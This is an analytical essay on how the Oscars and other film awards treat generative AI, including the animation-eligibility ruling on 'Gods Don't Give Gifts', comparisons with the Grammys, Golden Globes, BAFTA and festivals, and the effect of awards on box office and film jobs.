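Suppose two effects teams each have to flood a city. The first builds the streets as digital models and simulates the water. The second types descriptions into a video generator and keeps the best of 200 clips. Rule Two excludes neither team. A voter who follows it should judge the second team by what its artists decided, not by the fact that they used AI. Most of the authorship is theirs if they planned the streets, timed each wave and used the generator only for surface detail, but much less is theirs if they took whatever looked good.

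The paragraph is unclear about which work a human must have authored. It directs voters to "judge the achievement" but to consider human authorship "when choosing which movie to award". If a film has a human-written script but AI-generated sets, a production design voter who considers the whole movie will find that human authorship was central, while one who considers only the sets may not. Considering only the sets makes more sense, since the designer didn't write the script.

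Editors win awards for choosing and ordering shots. Software that finds every take of a line saves them time without making those choices. Generating a missing reaction shot is a bigger step, because it adds material that nobody filmed. Sound editors have long taken thunder and gunshots from commercial libraries, so a generated thunderclap changes little, but generating all the sound for a battle would replace much more of their work.

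Music may be less open to AI than it looks. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* suggested after the May announcement that generative AI would not make a film ineligible for best song or best animated feature. The November ruling showed this was too optimistic about animation, and it may also be too optimistic about songs. Under the originality rule that took *Better Man* off the song shortlist, a committee could decide that nobody "wrote" a song that the music program Suno produced from a one-line prompt. A composer who wrote the melodies and used AI to try out orchestrations would have a much better case for eligibility.

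Heavy AI use probably counts least against a director. Directors already work largely by describing what they want and choosing from what other people produce, and someone who generates every image with AI still does that, but some voters will feel that directing means working with a cast and crew. For Best Picture, the whole voting membership nominates and can weigh everything in the film, so most members will be judging its effects, sound and music from outside those crafts.

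### AI in recent films

Studios increasingly use AI for special effects and in pre- and post-production, according to *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026). Most of the uses that filmmakers have publicly described are small. For the first *Dune*, artists turned the desert people's eyes blue shot by shot. For *Dune: Part Two*, which won the visual effects award in 2025, the effects team trained a machine-learning model on those shots so that software could find the eyes. The makers of *A Complete Unknown* used AI in three brief wide shots to put Timothée Chalamet's likeness on a motorcycle stunt rider.

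*Alien: Romulus* went further by giving an android the face of Ian Holm, who died in 2020. The filmmakers combined another actor's performance, an animatronic puppet and AI face software, and the film received a visual effects nomination. Netflix told shareholders in October 2025 that filmmakers had used generative AI to make characters younger in the opening of *Happy Gilmore 2*. That film was released on streaming, so it wasn't an Oscar contender, but a cinema release could use the same technique.

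Pixar used neural style transfer, which applies the look of one image to another, on the fire characters in *Elemental*. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) distinguishes this from generative AI. The distinction is unclear, since the software produced imagery in a style it had learned. It doesn't matter under Rule Two, which treats generative AI and "other digital tools" alike, but it could affect the animated feature award, where a committee might have to decide how much of a character's movement came from an animator.

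Voters may also hear conflicting accounts of how much of a film's design is human work. Shortly before *The Brutalist* received a production design nomination, its editor, Dávid Jancsó, said that generative AI had helped create architectural drawings and buildings for the closing sequence. Brady Corbet, the director, replied that the production designer's team had not used AI to create or render any buildings, and that artists had drawn the images by hand.

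The Ankler complained that the Academy's neutrality is itself a choice and has turned the awards into "a referendum on how much machine assistance Hollywood is willing to bless". The complaint is fair, but the comparison is a little generous to the Academy, because its voters may not know how much machine assistance a film used.

### What effects voters see

Visual effects voters get more information than voters in most other categories. The ten or so shortlisted teams present their work in January at an event called the bake-off, where each shows a three-minute reel comparing shots before and after the effects work. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced a change in May 2026 that requires every member to watch these reels before voting on visual effects in the final round. Lang, the editor of the animation news site Cartoon Brew, compares this to the stricter viewing requirements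 in other craft categories.

The change should improve the voting, since a cinematographer or a publicist may not otherwise know that half of a street was digital. But a before-and-after reel reveals little about AI use. If it shows an actor in front of a green screen and then on a mountain, the mountain could be a painting, a digital model or an AI-generated image. The announcement doesn't require teams to label generated material.

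A team that wants credit for its own work could include intermediate stages, such as sketches, untextured models and rejected versions, but a team that relied on a generator has no reason to do so. The Academy could easily solve this problem by requiring a caption on each generated shot.

The Academy has announced no similar reel for editing or music, so members judging those categories rely mostly on the finished film and whatever its campaign chooses to tell them.

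### The definition of animation

Rule Seven of the Academy's rulebook for the 98th Oscars defines an animated film as one that gives characters or objects "the illusion of life" through movement created "by any human means". It describes animation as a "craft of human creation and manipulation of images" that makes inanimate objects perform, unlike live action, in which a camera captures the crucial movement "at speed". The announcement for the 99th Oscars listed no change to this rule, and Cartoon Contender quotes the same wording from the new rules.

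The film must run for more than 40 minutes, and at least 75% of its running time, excluding the opening and end credits, must include animation of the primary subject or subjects. A 90-minute film with 6 minutes of credits therefore needs 63 minutes of this animation, which is 75% of the remaining 84. Animated scenery doesn't count if the main characters are live actors.

*‘Coyote Vs. Acme’ Shakes Up Animated Feature Oscar Race* (Lang, 2026) explains that only part of the frame has to be animated, so it can contain live action too. If a cartoon dog appears in 70 minutes of a 90-minute film and shares 25 of them with a human actor, all 70 minutes count and the film passes. If the shared minutes didn't count, the film would have only 45 and fall well short.

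For the 97th Oscars, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2024) required animated films to use a frame-by-frame technique and said that motion capture was not by itself animation. The 98th rulebook dropped both provisions, so a motion-capture film now has to meet the general definition of animation. Raw capture data still looks more like live action, because sensors record a performer at normal speed just as a camera does. A studio has a better case that its film is animated if its animators changed the timing, exaggerated the poses or built the facial expressions themselves.

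The old wording would have made AI-generated films easier to exclude, because a video generator typically produces all the frames of a clip together, which is hard to call a frame-by-frame technique. The new definition relies on the looser phrase "human means". The definition first appeared in the same rulebook as the Rule Two paragraph on AI, so the people who drafted it may have had generators in mind, but the Academy hasn't said so.

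Entrants have to supply information showing how their film qualifies as animation. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences previously required this only if viewers could mistake the film for live action. Once the animation branch's committee decides which films are eligible, branch members can automatically vote on the nominees, and other members can opt in if they watch enough of the films.

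### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

Zack London worked as an illustrator for more than ten years before he turned to generative tools, according to *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar* (Martins, 2026). He posts his AI-generated science fiction online as Gossip Goblin. His first feature, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, consists of four stories set on a declining Earth where people can move their minds between bodies. Fable Studio, an AI company founded by Edward Saatchi, produced it. Fable had already attracted attention by generating episodes of *South Park*.

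Generative AI created every image in the film, as CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reported, but London told CBS that it wasn't a case of "I clicked a button and out came a movie". He wrote the script, and human actors performed all the voices. According to Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026), which drew on reports by CBS and *The Hollywood Reporter*, London said people made the music too. He said that about 31 people had spent a year on the film, working 60 hours a week.

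If all 31 people worked those hours for 50 weeks, the film took about 93,000 hours of work. That is a serious production, but the definition of animation concerns how the movement was created, not how long the work took. According to Martins, the film had no conventional team of animators. Generative models, supplied with a large collection of visual references, produced the characters' appearance and movement. Cartoon Contender found that the credits list animation leads, though a job title doesn't show what those people did. Reports differ on whether the musician Grimes appears in person or as a digital recreation.

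Fable planned an ordinary awards campaign, with billboards and advance screenings for Academy members. It entered the film for animated feature. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that Fable also entered it for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects.

The animation branch rejected the film. According to Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), which cites IndieWire, it did not meet the requirement that movement be created "by any human means". It is not among the 38 titles in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*. The Academy gave no detailed public reasons, so it isn't clear what evidence Fable submitted or which parts the committee found inadequate.

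The new acting and writing rules did not exclude the film, which had a good chance of satisfying them because it has human voices and a human script. The animation committee could have reached the same decision if the Academy had never adopted its May 2026 AI provisions.

Saatchi objected that the filmmakers had used AI as a creative tool, not as a replacement for human creativity. Fable said it would continue its campaign and appeal, although the Academy's rules don't allow appeals. Inquisitr reported the ruling when *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles on 4 December, but did not mention a decision on an appeal.

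Saatchi could also argue that the ruling conflicts with Rule Two, since a tool has plainly harmed this film's chances of a nomination. The Academy could reasonably answer that Rule Two governs how voters treat AI in an animated film, but the committee first has to decide whether the film is animated. The committee could refuse a live-action drama on the same grounds without penalizing the use of cameras.

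The film's other entries have separate conditions.

| Award | Main condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Animated feature | Movement created by human means | Ineligible, appeal planned |
| Adapted screenplay | Human-authored script and a screenwriting credit | No reported exclusion, and London wrote the script |
| Directing | No AI condition | No reported exclusion |
| Visual effects | No AI condition | No reported exclusion, shortlist due on 15 December |
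| Best Picture | Wider cinema release | No reported entry, and the release plan may be too late |

London wrote and directed the film, so he has a strong claim to be the human at the heart of it. Rule Two therefore suits him better than the definition of animation, because the rule concerns creative authorship in general and doesn't depend on who created the movement.

The film doesn't need live-action footage to compete for visual effects, as the branch has nominated animated features such as *The Nightmare Before Christmas* and *Kubo and the Two Strings*. But if it reached the bake-off, Fable would have to make a before-and-after reel with no earlier footage to use as the "before". It could show London's sketches or reference images instead, which would at least give voters some idea of the human contribution.

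The film looks unlikely to qualify for Best Picture because of its release schedule. Its Los Angeles run ends on 10 December, and its wide release is scheduled for 22 January 2027, 49 days after it opened. Under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, a Best Picture contender had 45 days to complete its wider run. Unless the film expands sooner or the Academy has relaxed that limit, it would be ineligible regardless of how its makers produced the images.

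### *Apollo 10½* and *Coyote vs. Acme*

In 2022 the Academy rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* because of its "extensive use" of live-action footage. Linklater filmed actors and used rotoscoping, in which artists draw over footage, for some of the animation. The footage served as reference, and none of it appears in the film. He told IndieWire that the decision "cuts off the creative flow for a certain kind of animated movie", according to GamesRadar's *Richard Linklater speaks out after the Academy rejects Apollo 10 ½*.

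Linklater appealed to the branch committee in a letter that No Film School published, and Netflix, the distributor, supported him. Cartoon Brew's *Filmmakers React As Academy Claims ‘Apollo 10 1/2’ Isn’t An Animated Film* reported the filmmakers' main argument, that they had used rotoscoping in less than 20% of the film. The producer Tommy Pallotta added that it supplied only the outlines of the characters. If that figure was right, more than 80% of the film was animation even without the rotoscoped material, enough to meet the 75% requirement. The Academy reversed its decision. The film wasn't nominated, but Pallotta considered its acceptance as animation a victory.

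This is somewhat encouraging for Fable, because it shows that a committee can change its mind when filmmakers explain their process. But Linklater had an apparent misunderstanding to correct, about how much live action his film contained, whereas Fable and the Academy seem to agree that a generator made the images in *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and disagree about whether that counts as animation. More detail about the process will help Fable only if it shows that people controlled the movement more closely than the committee assumed.

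Everyone accepts that the coyote in *Coyote vs. Acme* is animated, but the film also stars Will Forte as a human lawyer, and the only doubt was whether it contained enough animation. Gold Derby reported in August 2026 that the distributor would not enter the film because it might not, but the Academy ruled it eligible in October. Cartoon Contender says two earlier hybrids, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*, failed because they fell short of the 75% requirement. *Marcel the Shell with Shoes On* was a better precedent because it put animated characters in live-action settings and was nominated at the 2023 ceremony.

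The case of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* depended on whether generated movement counts as animation. Nearly the whole film qualifies if it does and almost none of it otherwise, so a percentage couldn't have settled the question.

### Whether directing a generator is animating

Fable's best argument is that software has generated part of the movement in animation for decades. A computer animator sets a character's main poses, and the computer calculates the frames between them. Other programs simulate hair, cloth and crowds without anyone placing each strand or person. Few people would say that using these tools disqualifies a Pixar film. London calls his method "a new form of CGI", and on this view a generator calculates more of each shot than earlier software did.

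The director of a conventional animated feature may never animate anything either. They describe a shot, review attempts and ask for changes, which is roughly what London did with a generator. The word "any" in "any human means" also suggests that the Academy wanted to admit unfamiliar methods. On that reading, writing a prompt and selecting from the results is a human means of creating movement, though not a traditional one.

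The best reply is that an animator who sets the main poses has already decided how the character moves. A text prompt leaves most of those decisions to the generator, including when the character blinks, how heavily she walks and which hand she uses to open the door. Although the team can reject a bad result, the generator still creates the movement.

The comparison with a conventional director also weakens Fable's case. A conventional director works with human animators, whose work qualifies the film as animation under the Academy's definition. If London gave similar instructions to a generator, no person did the animators' job for much of the movement.

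The committee's reading seems more natural. The definition refers to a "craft of human creation", a phrase that is hard to apply to movement that a team requested and then approved. But Cartoon Contender, which had doubted the film's eligibility before the ruling, was right to call the definition too vague, because a generator can work from more than text. If a crew member acts out a walk on video and the generator copies it, a human has created the movement, and the process resembles rotoscoping. If an artist draws a character at the start, middle and end of a shot and the generator fills in the rest, the process resembles ordinary computer animation.

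Fable would therefore have the strongest appeal if it could identify each shot in which people determined the movement. The behind-the-scenes documentary it has released might help, but a committee should give more weight to the original sketches, reference videos and intermediate versions.

The Academy could also have admitted the film and let voters decide. Cartoon Contender predicted in October that the film had no chance of a nomination, because so many animators dislike generative AI and the competition included *Toy Story 5* and *Wildwood*. Excluding it may therefore not have changed this year's nominees. But admitting it would have recognised generated movement as animation, and later entrants would have relied on that precedent.

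The ruling also affects conventional studios. If generated movement doesn't count as animation, people must animate the main characters for at least 67.5 minutes of a 90-minute film, which leaves up to 22.5 minutes for generated character movement. Generated backgrounds wouldn't count toward that limit. The Academy hasn't confirmed that it would count this way, or said how it would treat a shot that a generator produced and an animator then corrected. Conventional studios are likely to have many such shots, so they need an answer more than Fable does.

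## How other awards handle AI

Most other film awards also accept AI in filmmaking, but they differ on how much human work an entry needs and whether entrants must declare their AI use. The actors' union bars fully generated performances from its awards. The Grammys and the Golden Globes require a minimum human contribution, and the Golden Globes also make every entrant describe the generative AI in a film. BAFTA, the Emmys and the big European festivals leave most of the judgement to voters, juries or programmers.

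### Barring generated performances

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has the bluntest rule. For its 33rd Actor Awards, which cover 2026 releases and take place on 28 February 2027, it accepts "only human performances" and excludes those "fully generated by artificial intelligence". A human performance with AI enhancements can compete if the performer consented to them under the union's contract.

Producers can understand a rule like this before they start filming. The union can also check consent more easily than the Academy, because films made within its jurisdiction must be under a union contract, so the paperwork should exist. An entry also needs the actor's permission, which a synthetic performer cannot give. An estate can enter a dead actor's work, so Val Kilmer's heirs could submit his role in *As Deep as the Grave*, but the performance would be ineligible if software generated all of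 it.

The rule's weak point is the word "fully". If an actor records one line and software generates the rest of the role, the performance isn't fully generated, yet few people would call it human. The awards committee would have to decide such cases, and nobody can challenge its decision. It would also have to know how the performance was made. That is easy with Tilly Norwood, whose makers advertise the character as AI, but much harder with a minor role that a producer credits to an invented human name.

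### Requiring enough human work

The Grammys had an AI rule well before the Oscars did. It first appeared in the rulebook for the 66th awards, held in early 2024, according to The National Law Review's *And the Winner Is… Human AI-Generated Music Ineligible for Grammys*. The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), published in June, still require human authorship that is "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial). The human contribution must also be relevant to the category.

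If a songwriter writes the lyrics and Suno generates the melody and singing, the song can enter a songwriting category, because the rule accepts meaningful human work on "the music and/or lyrics", but not a performance category, because no human performed it. This seems fairer than accepting or rejecting the whole recording, since each award honours a different craft.

Under the same rulebook, if someone translates a lyric for release in another language, only the original writer is ever eligible. The Oscars' writing rule leaves the question of translation open, but by that logic, the screenwriter in Seoul whose Korean script a chatbot translated would remain its author.

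The Recording Academy decided the best-known Grammy dispute over AI on grounds other than its authorship rule. In 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter submitted "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. Harvey Mason jr., the academy's chief executive, first said it was eligible because a human had written it. Days later he said it was ineligible because neither the artists nor their label had cleared the vocals and the song was not commercially available. The Beatles' "Now and Then", which used software to isolate John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape, had neither problem and won best rock performance in February 2025.

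The Golden Globes (2026) require much more human work than the Grammys. They issued their rules on 7 May, six days after the Academy's announcement, and last updated them on 30 July. AI doesn't disqualify a film if human direction, judgement and authorship "remain primary throughout the production process". An acting entry must be "primarily derived from the work of the credited performer", who must also have authorised any AI use. In other categories, the core creative work must come primarily from credited people. A composer who wrote a quarter of a score and generated the rest would have almost no case for eligibility at the Globes, though a decent one at the Grammys.

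Gizmodo's *The Golden Globes’ AI Rules Are Way Less Strict Than the Oscars’* called the Globes' boundaries "somewhat blurrier". That is fair for acting, where the word "primarily" in the Globes' rule allows some generated work. But the headline is wrong for directing and music, where the Globes set a condition on AI and the Oscars do not.

The Globes' animation rule is also more explicit. Animators must create or significantly shape the movement through "frame-by-frame techniques", so *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which the Academy rejected as animation, would probably fail there too. The film would have a better chance at BAFTA if it had a UK release. BAFTA defines an animated film as one that is primarily animated and has a significant number of animated major characters, and doesn't specify how the movement must be made.

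We Rave You's *Recording Academy addresses AI concerns in its new guidelines* (2026) criticized the Grammys for having no numerical standard for the human share of a work. Any threshold would require someone to measure that share. The Recording Academy does use numbers where it can, and requires more than 66% of an album's playing time to be new recordings. Playing time is easy to measure, but authorship has no comparable unit.

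The Globes' committee has to consider how far AI determined the performer's expression, movement or vocal delivery, and may not rely on screen time alone. In the earlier thriller example, software generated 14 of the lead actress's 60 minutes on screen. She would probably be eligible, since most of the acting is hers. But if those 14 minutes include her confession, the committee could reasonably decide that AI shaped too much of the role. These are the right factors to consider, but her producer can't know in advance whether she will be eligible.

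### Making entrants disclose AI use

Every Golden Globes entry must describe "any generative AI used anywhere in the production", including changes to a credited performer's face or voice, whereas the Academy asks about AI use only when it has doubts. The Golden Globes eligibility committee can follow up with a request for more material, and a late answer may make the entry ineligible.

Under the Golden Globes' present rules, the producers of *The Brutalist* would have had to disclose the use of software to alter Adrien Brody's Hungarian when they entered the film. Brody won a Golden Globe for the role on 5 January 2025, before the editor's interview had drawn attention to the software. It is less clear whether voters would have known about the software under these rules, because the disclosure goes to the committee and the rules don't guarantee that anyone else will see it.

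Disclosure depends on honesty, but even honest producers can file inaccurate disclosures. A large film may use a dozen effects companies, and the producer who fills in the form may not know that an artist at one of them generated a background. The word "anywhere" is also so broad that most big productions will soon have something to declare. A committee that receives hundreds of long, cautious statements may struggle to find the few that matter.

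Three other awards have clearer penalties for false or rule-breaking entries than the Oscars do. The Golden Globes committee can reject an entry form that contains significant factual errors, BAFTA can revoke a nomination if the entrant gave false information, and the Recording Academy can take back a Grammy if the entry broke its rules.

Disclosure can fail even when an entrant mentions AI, as happened at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. Boris Eldagsen won a category with an AI-generated image, then refused the prize and said he had entered to test whether competitions were ready for AI. The organisers said he had described the image to them beforehand as a "co-creation" using AI. They later accused him of deliberately misleading them and removed him from the competition. Requiring entrants to state which parts of an image a camera had recorded would have prevented much of the argument.

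Definition's *AI & the craft* reports that the Sundance, Leeds, Banff and Cambridge festivals all ask filmmakers to disclose their use of AI. On its form for non-fiction films, Sundance asks how the filmmakers will tell their audience about generative AI and, if they don't plan to, why not. The question makes particular sense for documentaries, because viewers may mistake a generated image for a record of a real event.

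The Berlin film festival also asks about AI, but only to learn how filmmakers are using it. Its director, Tricia Tuttle, said in November 2025 that the entry form had asked about AI for the first time and that this was "not to make rules at this stage", according to Screen Daily. The Star's *AI revolution looms over film industry* (2026) reported that the festival said in February 2026 it did not intend to issue any statements on AI in film. Filmmakers probably answer more honestly when their answers have no consequences, so Berlin may get better information than the Globes.

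### Leaving it to voters and programmers

BAFTA's rule most resembles the Academy's general paragraph on AI. BAFTA introduced it after a consultation with the industry, when entries opened in July 2026 for the 2027 Film Awards. Under the rule, the awards honour "outstanding human achievement" "regardless of the tools", and BAFTA may request information about AI use and "the extent of human creative involvement". Televisual reports an almost identical clause for BAFTA's television awards.

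The Television Academy, which awards the Emmys, announced a shorter AI rule on 9 January 2026. It "reserves the right to inquire about the use of AI" and says its recognition centres on human storytelling. The announcement named no consequences, even for excessive use, as The A.V. Club pointed out in *The Emmys reserve the right to ask if you used AI*.

Voters can weigh AI use against everything else in a performance or film, while an eligibility committee can only admit or refuse an entry. Leaving the judgment to voters also copes better with new technology, because nobody has to rewrite a definition every year. BAFTA tells members to abstain in a category if their knowledge of advances in that craft is out of date, though it can hardly check whether they comply.

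The drawback of BAFTA's approach is that entrants don't know the standard in advance. Two voters may judge the same corrected accent differently. BAFTA won't discuss why an entry missed the longlist or a nomination, so losing doesn't help a studio decide whether to use the same software next year. Entrants can at least appeal to BAFTA over a film's eligibility before voting starts.

The Writers Guild Awards have no AI clause. The WGA's *Original & Adapted Screenplay Submissions*, which closed on 20 November 2026, requires that a script come from a project under the Guild's contract or that of a listed foreign guild, and that any WGA writing credits be final. Eligibility therefore depends on working under a union contract rather than on human authorship, and AI matters only through the contract's terms. Under those terms, a Guild writer who lightly revised a generated draft could hold the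 sole credit and enter, while a novice who wrote every word of a non-union film could not.

Sources conflict on whether Cannes restricts AI. Boorghani's *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films* says the festival excludes AI-generated scripts, images and performances from the competition for its top prize, the Palme d'Or. The festival's 2026 regulations, *Feature Films in Official Selection*, contain no such exclusion and don't mention AI. In May, Newsday reported that the festival was not issuing a ban for the time being.

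Cannes has "sole discretion" over its selection, so its programmers can turn away every AI film without a written rule. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Thierry Frémaux, the festival's director, gave a strong warning about AI at the opening press conference. His warning suggests that a mostly generated film would have a hard time getting in, though its makers might never learn whether AI was the reason.

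The Venice Film Festival appears more welcoming to AI. The PDF of La Biennale di Venezia's *Regulations* for the September 2026 festival includes "works created with the contribution of Artificial Intelligence" in the cinema the festival aims to promote, but the version on the festival's website omits the phrase. Even where it appears, the phrase doesn't specify how a jury should treat a partly AI-generated performance.

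According to Boorghani, a small website, the Writers Guild of America East withdrew its support from the Urbanworld festival over a programme of AI films.

### One film under all the rules

Suppose a US company, working under union contracts, makes a drama about a ferry crew. It releases the film in American and British cinemas on 14 August 2026 and the soundtrack album the same day. Human actors play every role except the harbour master, a supporting character whose face, movement and voice are all AI-generated. The writer drafted the whole 100-page script, then used a chatbot to revise ten scenes, with the company's consent, and kept about five pages of its wording. The composer wrote 30 of the film's 50 minutes of music, AI generated 12 from her themes, and the other 8 are licensed songs.

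The table assumes the film meets every condition unrelated to AI. It also treats each festival separately, because Cannes and Venice want films that no other international festival has shown.

| Award | Human cast | AI harbour master | Revised script | AI-assisted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscars | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | No AI condition, though the music committee could object |
| Golden Globes | Eligible | Ineligible | Probably eligible, with disclosure | Probably eligible, with disclosure |
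| BAFTA | Eligible | Probably ineligible, with no performer to name | Eligible, voters decide | Depends how BAFTA counts the generated music |
| Actor Awards | Eligible | Ineligible | No award | No award |
| Writers Guild Awards | No award | No award | Eligible | No award |
| Grammys | No acting award | No acting award | No award | Probably eligible |
| Emmys | Television only | Television only | Television only | Television only |
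| Cannes | Jury decides | No written bar | No written bar | No separate award |
| Venice | Jury decides | No written bar | No written bar | No separate award |
| Berlin | Jury decides | No announced bar | No announced bar | No separate award |

The AI-generated harbour master has almost no chance of winning an acting award anywhere, even at festivals with no written rule against it, because there is no actor to receive the award. The role shouldn't make the film ineligible for the main prize at the Oscars, the Globes or BAFTA. The Globes' committee could object if AI had displaced human direction across the production, but one supporting character is unlikely to show that.

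The score is the hardest part to classify. BAFTA normally requires more than 70% of a film's music to be an original score written for it. If the generated music counts as original score, the share is 42 of 50 minutes, or 84%, and the film meets the requirement. If only the composer's own 30 minutes count, the share is 60%, which BAFTA may or may not accept. The composer has to sign a breakdown of the music, so she would need to ask BAFTA how to classify the 12 generated minutes.

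The producer also has to give the Globes and the Academy consistent answers. The Globes require a description of the chatbot, the harbour master and the generated music, whereas the Academy may never ask about them. If it does, leaving out something the producer told the Globes would look worse than the AI use itself.

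## What the rules can change for film workers and audiences

The Academy's AI rules can affect hiring only if a producer wants an acting or writing award. The Academy normally gives 20 acting nominations and 10 writing nominations a year, among hundreds of eligible films, so most productions have no realistic chance of one. Even serious contenders have less money at stake than the attention the Oscars receive suggests.

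### What a nomination is worth

Nelson and colleagues (2001), in *What's an Oscar Worth?*, compared the weekly box office of nominated films with that of a matched sample of other films and found substantial gains from nominations for Best Picture and the two leading acting awards. In 2012 dollars, a leading acting nomination added about $684,000 and a Best Picture nomination $6.9 million, according to Flavorwire's *How Much Do Movies REALLY Profit from Oscar Nominations and Wins?* The films date from 1978 to 1987, long before streaming, so the ten-to-one ratio between the two gains is probably a better guide today than the dollar amounts.

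Eva Deuchert's team studied the 204 most successful films of each year from 1990 to 2000 and concluded that most of the extra revenue from the Oscars came from the nomination and little from the win, according to Pacific Standard's *Oscar Winners Should Thank Their Economist*. Three economists who studied weekly data from 1999 to 2011 found that a Best Picture nomination lost much of its value after the Academy doubled the number of nominees to ten, according to Holy Cross Magazine's *Is an Oscar Best Picture Nomination Worth Less Now*.

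A blog analysis, *Need a quick 2 million?*, estimates what eight Best Picture nominees would have earned in early 2024 without their nominations. Other films' daily takings fell by 47% after the announcement, and the analysis assumes that each nominee's would have fallen by the same proportion. *American Fiction*, which had been earning $302,000 a day, would have dropped to $161,000, but it earned $432,000. Over 22 days, the estimated gains for all eight films total about $18 million, an average of $2.2 million each. They range from almost nothing for *Poor Things* to about $6 million for *American Fiction*.

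That 47% estimate may be wrong because the published list of comparison films includes *Inside Out 2* and *Wicked*, which opened months after the period in question. The same blog's follow-up, *An Oscar nomination earns an extra $2 million*, is more useful because it covers 27 nomination announcements. The nominees' share of ticket sales jumped by 4.1 percentage points at the announcement, but total sales showed no clear change. The best estimate was a 6.9% rise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.4% fall to a 20.7% rise. Nominations therefore seem mainly to move audiences from one film to another. If the Academy bars a synthetic performance, another film gets the nomination and the extra sales, and the industry earns about the same overall.

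Few films compete seriously for Oscars. In the follow-up's data, 206 of 9,036 films, or about 2.3%, were nominated for Best Picture. To study what happens to films that aim for the Oscars and miss, Rossman and Schilke (2012), in *Close, But No Cigar*, scored films from 1985 to 2009 on how closely they resembled recent nominees in genre, plot, release date and other features known before release. High-scoring films earned unusually good returns if they were nominated and made large losses if they weren't. On average, high-scoring films did no better or worse than others.

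Their measure of returns divides box office by production budget, so it leaves out campaign spending, which can be large. Netflix spent $25 million on its campaign for *Roma*, according to The Nation, and received ten nominations and three wins. Streaming may also have changed what a nomination is worth. Luminate's *Oscar's Search For Streaming Gold* found that, in a sample of recent contenders, the ceremony and a film's arrival on a streaming service raised viewing more than nominations did.

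### How an award rule could affect hiring

Suppose a studio is considering an AI-generated lead for a drama. The film could still compete for Best Picture, so the only certain loss is eligibility for an acting nomination. If a human lead would have had a 10% chance of a nomination worth $684,000 at the box office, the expected loss is about $68,000. Many leading actors cost far more than that, so the added box office revenue alone wouldn't justify hiring one.

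A studio that uses an AI-generated lead has more to fear from Academy voters than from the rule itself. Actors are the Academy's largest branch, and the film would probably do badly with them in the Best Picture vote. But they could have voted against it without the new rule, so the rule is only partly responsible for that deterrent.

The rule may have more influence through actors' contracts. Rossman and Schilke note that stars commonly work for well below their usual fee on films that might win them prizes. An actress who normally earns $5 million might accept $1 million for a prestige drama. If the producer later uses AI to generate her most important scenes, she could lose the chance of an award that made the lower fee worthwhile. Her agent therefore has reason to demand a clause protecting her eligibility, on top of the consent terms in the union contract, and the producer has reason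 to agree because her lower fee saves $4 million. A well-known screenwriter could ask the studio to promise not to add generated scenes.

An unknown actor has no such discount to offer, so clauses like these would mostly help people who are already successful. The financial rewards of winning are uneven too. A Colgate University thesis cited by Fortune (2016) found that an Oscar greatly increased male actors' earning power but had no significant effect for actresses.

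The rule also has the least influence over the kinds of film that may use generated characters most. In Rossman and Schilke's data, drama, war, history and biography were the genres most closely associated with nominations, while horror, science fiction, action and family films were usually at the bottom. A monster film, for example, is unlikely to receive an acting nomination whether or not it uses AI.

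### AI and the loss of film jobs

The US film and television industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its total, according to Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). The losses continued in June this year, when film and sound recording companies lost 3,600 jobs while the US economy as a whole added 57,000, according to Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026).

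It is hard to say how many of these losses AI caused. Politano says media companies disclose little about their AI use because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. His best evidence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. AI replacing workers could explain this pattern, but so could audiences moving from films to social media, which Politano lists among the other causes.

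Los Angeles has better figures on those other causes. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) states that cinema film production in the county fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025, and that a county report attributes more than three quarters of the fall to lost market share. That leaves less than 13 of the 52 percentage points for everything else, including AI. AI could still have reduced the number of people working on each film, which a count of productions wouldn't show.

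Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) summarises a report for several Hollywood unions that describes a similar shift nationally. The share of major-studio film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the US fell from 72% to 43%. The unions have an interest in drawing attention to this, but their report attributes much of the damage to foreign locations, even though AI would have been easy to blame.

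The end of the streaming boom also explains part of the decline in film and television jobs. The number of US streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. In 2025, Los Angeles County had 36.3% fewer film and television jobs than at the 2022 peak, but 21.3% fewer than in 2019, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the starting year. AI is less likely to have been the main cause of the early losses because employment was already falling in 2023, when strikes stopped much of the work and AI video was still primitive.

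AI may have become more important since then. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) argues that payroll data don't fit the popular view that ChatGPT caused job losses in the information sector, which includes film. But ChatGPT doesn't make films, and later video and voice tools threaten film workers more directly.

In a survey of 1,250 US workers across industries, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 6% said they had found a role AI created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost work to AI and not found another job. It is also weak evidence about film, where job losses have been much heavier than in the economy as a whole.

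Dubbing and translation are probably the clearest cases of AI displacing film workers. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, describe AI-assisted dubbing and subtitling as standard for streaming platforms. Wellings calls human work in these fields "nearly obsolete" but gives no figures. The Oscars have no award for either craft, so the Academy's rules don't protect these workers.

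### Whether audiences want AI labels

The rules also matter to audiences, who can now take an acting nomination to mean that a human gave the performance. Research on advertising and news suggests that many people would value this kind of information, but it is less clear how a label would affect their opinion of a film.

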